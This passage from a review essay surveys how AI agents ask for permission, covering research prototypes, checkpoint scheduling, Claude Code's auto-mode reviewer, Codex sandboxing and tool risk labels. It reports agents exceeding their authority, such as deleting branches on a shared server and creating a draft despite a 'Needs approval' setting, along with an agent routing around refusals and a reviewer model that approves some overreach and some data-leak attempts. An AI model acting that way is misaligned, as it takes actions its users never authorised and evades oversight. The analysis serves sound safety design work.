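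Yan's participants had to choose rules for whole classes before they had seen any actions. ConLeash, the system described in *Options, Not Clicks*, instead waits for a real request and then offers the user a rule based on it. For example, when an agent asks to search a file in a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches of just that file or of the whole folder. Later searches within the chosen limits run without a prompt, but if the agent tries to search the user's home directory, the system prompts the user again. ConLeash describes every call by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by what the action does. A fixed procedure then checks whether the call fits within what the user has already allowed.

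Users can also state absolute prohibitions, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. The system enforces these even if a broader permission would allow the action. If an agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, the system treats the archive as sensitive and blocks the email.

In a study with 16 people, participants chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often when it came with limits like these as when it covered a whole tool. This suggests that people in Yan's experiment were reluctant to commit partly because the rules were too broad, but it doesn't show that participants chose good rules. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, which is weak evidence that it protected them, since people in Yan's least protected group also felt in control. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, the system automatically permitted 98.3% of harmless calls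 and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the limits. Those figures measure how well the software enforces a given limit, not whether users set the right one.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving users in permission decisions. They implemented six "permission assistants" and ran them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. According to Yan, one assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulations showed that a rule suitable for one case may not fit a later one. If a user approves an email to a colleague, for example, the assistant has to guess whether the approval covers everyone at the company, every message to that colleague or only messages about the same project. If it guesses wrong, it can authorise something the user never considered.

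Brigham and colleagues found that input from users can greatly strengthen privacy and security and that help from AI can reduce users' mental effort, but no design was best in every scenario. With simulated users, researchers can easily test many designs under the same conditions, including on users who tire of prompts. But simulated users can't show how real people would behave. In Yan's study, real participants approved 24 overreach actions after saying "never", and a simulated user who followed stated preferences would have refused them.

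Yan suggests a more cautious version, in which the system would wait until the user had approved several messages to the same person, then offer a rule for that person, which the user would have to confirm. It would still ask about new recipients. This reduces the guesswork but works only if the earlier approvals were deliberate. Predicting a user's choices from earlier ones has the same limitation.

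### Checking partway through a task

In all these experiments, people were asked about one action at a time. Checks can also come at chosen points in a task, each covering several steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the points that take the least of the user's time. They began by watching eight people use agents that showed their work only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually searched the steps from the beginning, found the first error, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid every later step. Checking each step would avoid this but would take so long that, as one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

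Their model weighs these costs. If the user has verified the work up to step i and the next check comes at step j, the expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + F + A(m) + R(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes, and R(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once step x is verified. The sum covers each step m where the first error could have occurred. D(m) is the time to find that error, F is the time to explain the correction, and A(m) is the time the agent needs to redo the work from step m to step j. A program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and picks the checkpoints that give the lowest expected time.

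An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. The model therefore puts more checks where errors are likely. In a five-step example, the second step succeeds 70% of the time and the later ones 85% or 90%. A user who has verified step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Every participant tried both scheduled checks and a single check at the end. Scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

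Scheduled checks saved time mainly when the error came early. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle about 2% less, and those with a late error 4.5% more. The average saving therefore depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the shopping agent got only 87.5% of its steps right. With a more reliable agent, checks would save less time, and the model would schedule fewer of them. The experiment also compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show whether the schedule works better than a simpler rule, such as checking every four steps.

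This approach decides when to interrupt based on how likely an error is, which the five questions of 2012 left out. Participants' sense of risk was a poor guide to that likelihood. They considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often made mistakes when shopping.

But the model counts only time, so it leaves out how severe a mistake is. It assumes the agent can go back and fix any mistake, such as a wrong item in a shopping basket. If the agent emails the wrong person at step 3, a check at step 6 comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to include money and risk, and adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. A platform would then need scheduled checks for mistakes the agent can fix and prior approval for actions nobody can undo.

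## How approval works in agents people use

Michael and Roesner's review gives the best outside view of permission systems in current agents. They compared 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, with five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended towards extremes, either prompting the user often or having a language model approve actions with little sign of what it had allowed or why. Michael and Roesner also cite the 2012 paper on what users lose when a platform grants permissions automatically.

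### Five agents in early summer 2026

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents from two companies: the ordinary chatbots Claude and ChatGPT; Claude Cowork and Codex, which work with files on the user's computer; and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine. They set up a new account for each agent and, where they could, connected a test Gmail account or gave the agent access to a folder. They tried the same tasks under every available setting, then withdrew permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

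In chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

Claude's chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even though the setting was "Needs approval". According to the browser's log, it had marked the request as needing no approval. Creating a draft without approval does little harm, and the 2012 procedure would grant that permission automatically. But a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked, and the only way to be sure that no request went through unseen was to block the tool.

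Permissions in Claude Cowork were hard to revoke. Once the user let a session read or delete files in a folder, the session kept that permission even when reopened later, but new sessions started without it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the user could revoke the permission only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

Michael and Roesner treated all five agents as closed-source and judged them only by their behaviour, although OpenAI publishes code for Codex, including its automatic reviewer. Agents don't always behave consistently, but the researchers reproduced the email result at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's maker, on 2 July.

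### What researchers have proposed instead

Michael and Roesner found three aims among the 21 proposals. Twelve try to save users the work of writing rules, for instance by accepting plain English or predicting the rules from the task. Eleven express rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, meaning that an ordinary program or the user makes the decision, not a language model that might answer differently next time. No proposal fully achieves all three aims.

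The commercial agents mostly achieved none of them except deterministic enforcement, which includes asking the user. Four of the five products relied on asking the user, but only three of the 21 proposals do, and researchers have largely been designing ways to avoid these prompts.

Most of the products let people change a permission later, despite the trouble with Cowork, but only six of the 21 research proposals clearly do. This is a serious omission, because a user who can't withdraw a bad rule remains bound by it for as long as the agent runs.

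### What a 93% approval rate can mean

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, prompts the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August, the company reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people read the prompts. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who clicked "yes" without looking would approve 100%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Boredom can't explain that rate, so most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably fine.

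A planted request is a better test, as it was for Windows prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

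This is far worse than in Yan's approval group or the three-week experiment by Vance and colleagues, where people refused more than half of what they should have refused. But Yan's participants had little to do except judge requests, and Vance's had passed a quiz on what to reject. The coding testers had other work, as most people do when a prompt appears. Even at the start, they were below the 20% minimum that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

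The testers worked in a test environment, though, with none of their own code at risk, so some may have approved commands they would have refused in their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping. Both are reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but it would need a very large correction to indicate good supervision.

People are more passive about some approvals than others. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. They often reject a plan just because they don't like it, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that the same people will read and push back when the question concerns the result they want, as Felt and colleagues expected with trusted UI.

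### Anthropic's automatic reviewer

Anthropic says it introduced auto mode because permission prompts had driven people to worse alternatives. Users could run Claude Code in a sandbox, which takes work to set up and often cuts off the network, or turn off all permission checks with a single option. According to the company's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do nearly anything the shell can.

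People in Yan's experiment rarely chose "allow", but they had not yet seen any prompts when they set their rules. Developers who have answered hundreds of prompts may be more willing to let an agent act without asking, although this could also be because they are more confident with computers.

In auto mode, a language model takes over most of the approvals. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

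- Reading and searching files goes ahead without review, as does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them through version control.
- Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the reviewer.

The first two tiers are automatic grants, and the reasoning behind the second resembles the first question in the 2012 procedure. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest rules, such as those for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

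The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same evidence again with step-by-step reasoning. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so the agent can't argue for approval and hidden instructions in a web page don't reach the reviewer. This limited view also means the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose name the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

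Anthropic also had to decide which actions count as user initiated, the question that was hardest to carry over from phones. Under the strict rule it chose, whatever the agent decides by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. In one incident from Anthropic's own log, an agent took a similar request as permission to do that and deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

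In the March tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also let through 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. Even with a strict rule, the model has to interpret what people meant, and in most of the misses that the company examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

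When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is better than what happened to the practitioner whose agent switched to another route after several refusals, but it depends on the agent following the instruction.

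Automated reviewers miss some risky actions, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked each action. By August, it was comparing auto mode with the typical user. In the tester study, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

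Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another mode. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Michael and Roesner's findings about Claude therefore describe an earlier arrangement. People now at least hear that software reviews actions in their place.

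### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex. The sandbox limits what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In the usual setup, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, with the network turned off. It asks before changing anything outside the folder or using the internet.

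Codex's recommendations also depend on whether edits can be undone. It recommends this setup only if the folder is under version control, and otherwise recommends starting the agent with read-only access. Codex makes the version history read-only, so a careless command can't destroy the record needed to undo edits, but work that hasn't been saved to that history is still at risk.

A boundary like this is easy to enforce because software can check where a command reaches without judging what it is for. But it is a poor measure of harm, since fetching a public web page crosses it and wiping an afternoon's unsaved work inside the folder does not.

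*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a separate agent reviewed them instead and approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

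At the 150 calls an hour estimated earlier for coding agents, 720 prompts in 10,000 actions would mean about 11 an hour. Three in 10,000 would mean one every 22 hours of active work. Such a rare prompt might well get the user's attention, but it would come after many hours without one and concern a step in a task the user may have stopped following. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox setup, and that automatic review does not guarantee security.

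OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to make automatic review standard. In September 2026, *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide, recommended starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop app users had to turn on automatic review or full access in the settings before either appeared as a choice.

The settings keep changing. Under a policy called "untrusted", Codex ran commands from a list of known safe ones without asking and asked the user about the rest. According to Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026), OpenAI removed both the policy and the list in the version of 20 August. Users can now set Codex to ask when needed, never ask, or ask only about the kinds of request they choose and refuse the others.

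Users can write a rule that requires their approval every time an agent runs a particular command, such as one that sends code to a shared server. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* shows that OpenAI's 5 November release added documentation for rules that require fresh human approval. Such a rule creates a narrow approval class, but the user has to know which commands need one.

### Friction that depends on the consequence

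Some products come closer to the 2012 idea of sorting by harm. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page from about late August 2026, covers apps, such as email, that people connect to the chatbot. Depending on the account and the app, a user can have ChatGPT always ask first, or let it read, take low-risk actions, or do everything without asking. The page is newer than the walkthrough, which found no way to approve actions in advance.

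OpenAI's page says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending a message, changing security settings and making a purchase. Severity and reversibility were also the first two questions in 2012. But the page lists "creating, editing, or deleting a file or record" as a single example, although creating a note and deleting an archive carry very different risks. It also doesn't list low-risk actions, so someone who picks that setting has to trust OpenAI's classification without being able to inspect it.

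Surveys found that many people would want a say over even modest purchases, so a purchase seems a natural point for a browser agent to stop. According to the help page, a purchase at any price may lead to a review, but the page covers connected apps and is not evidence that an agent controlling a browser will pause at a checkout. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found that permissions were often too coarse and that the system could receive broader access than users had approved in an interaction.

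Coding tools offer clearer examples. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a system that approves most file edits automatically but asks before editing critical files, including those that commonly hold passwords and those that determine which outside software a project installs. The user can add files to the list. OpenAI sorts internet destinations in a similar way for its own use of Codex: the agent may reach expected sites, can't reach forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Both systems look at the details of a request, not just the name of the tool, which solves part of the problem with shell commands. But checking file names isn't enough to distinguish a harmless edit to a critical file from a ruinous one.

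### Who labels the tools

Many agents use tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool carry four labels, called hints. These indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems.

The labels look like ready-made approval classes, and Codex partly uses them that way. It always requires approval for a call to an outside tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only.

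The maker of a tool assigns its labels, whereas on Android, Google decided which permissions were "dangerous" and app developers could not reclassify them. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) points out that nothing in the standard prevents a malicious maker from labeling a destructive tool read-only. Under the standard, agents are instead supposed to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

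A platform should trust a read-only label less than a destructive one. If a tool's maker wrongly labels it destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if the maker wrongly labels it read-only, the user may lose data without seeing a prompt first. A platform can therefore safely let any label add prompts, but should let a label remove them only when it has another reason to believe the label. Codex's rule for conflicting labels is an example of letting a label add prompts.

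Labels can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. Users are happier with a tool that triggers fewer prompts, so its maker is mildly tempted to choose the lower-risk label. Waghmare and Sufi also found that careful people disagree about how to classify a tool.

Many toolmakers don't label their tools. According to the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the standard made labels optional so that publishing a tool would take little work. An agent should assume that an unlabelled tool can change and destroy things and reach outside systems, but agents differ in how strictly they do this. Strict agents will constantly ask users to approve harmless unlabelled tools, while lenient ones will let some dangerous tools run without asking.

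Even an accurate label describes a tool and not a call, so it has the same weakness as a single rule for the shell.

### The four mechanisms in current products

| Product feature | Closest mechanism of 2012 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Codex edits files inside the project folder | Automatic grant | A sandbox limits the damage |
| Codex asks before using the internet | Confirmation dialog | The agent, not an app, makes the request |
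| "Always allow" and rules for commands | Install-time warning | The user often decides in the middle of a task |
| Claude Code presents a plan | Trusted UI | The plan need not show every later action |
| A model reviews each action | None | The answer depends on the task and can vary |

"Always allow" also resembles Android's first-use dialogs, where one answer covers every later use. Automatic review has no counterpart in the 2012 paper, because Felt and colleagues assumed a designer would choose the mechanism for each permission in advance.

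Trusted UI is the rarest of the four. Claude Code's plan is the nearest example among these products, though only a partial one. Codex now lets users expand the details of a proposed edit while an approval prompt is open, but this is still a dialog, just with more information. Trusted UI is probably rare because it takes more work to build. A company can put one standard box in front of any tool, but good previews of an email, a payment and a database change require three different screens.

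For some tasks, existing apps already have screens where the user can review and approve an agent's work. If an agent's connection to Gmail has separate permissions for drafting and sending, the user can allow drafting and block sending. The agent then writes the message, and the user reads it in Gmail, corrects it and sends it.
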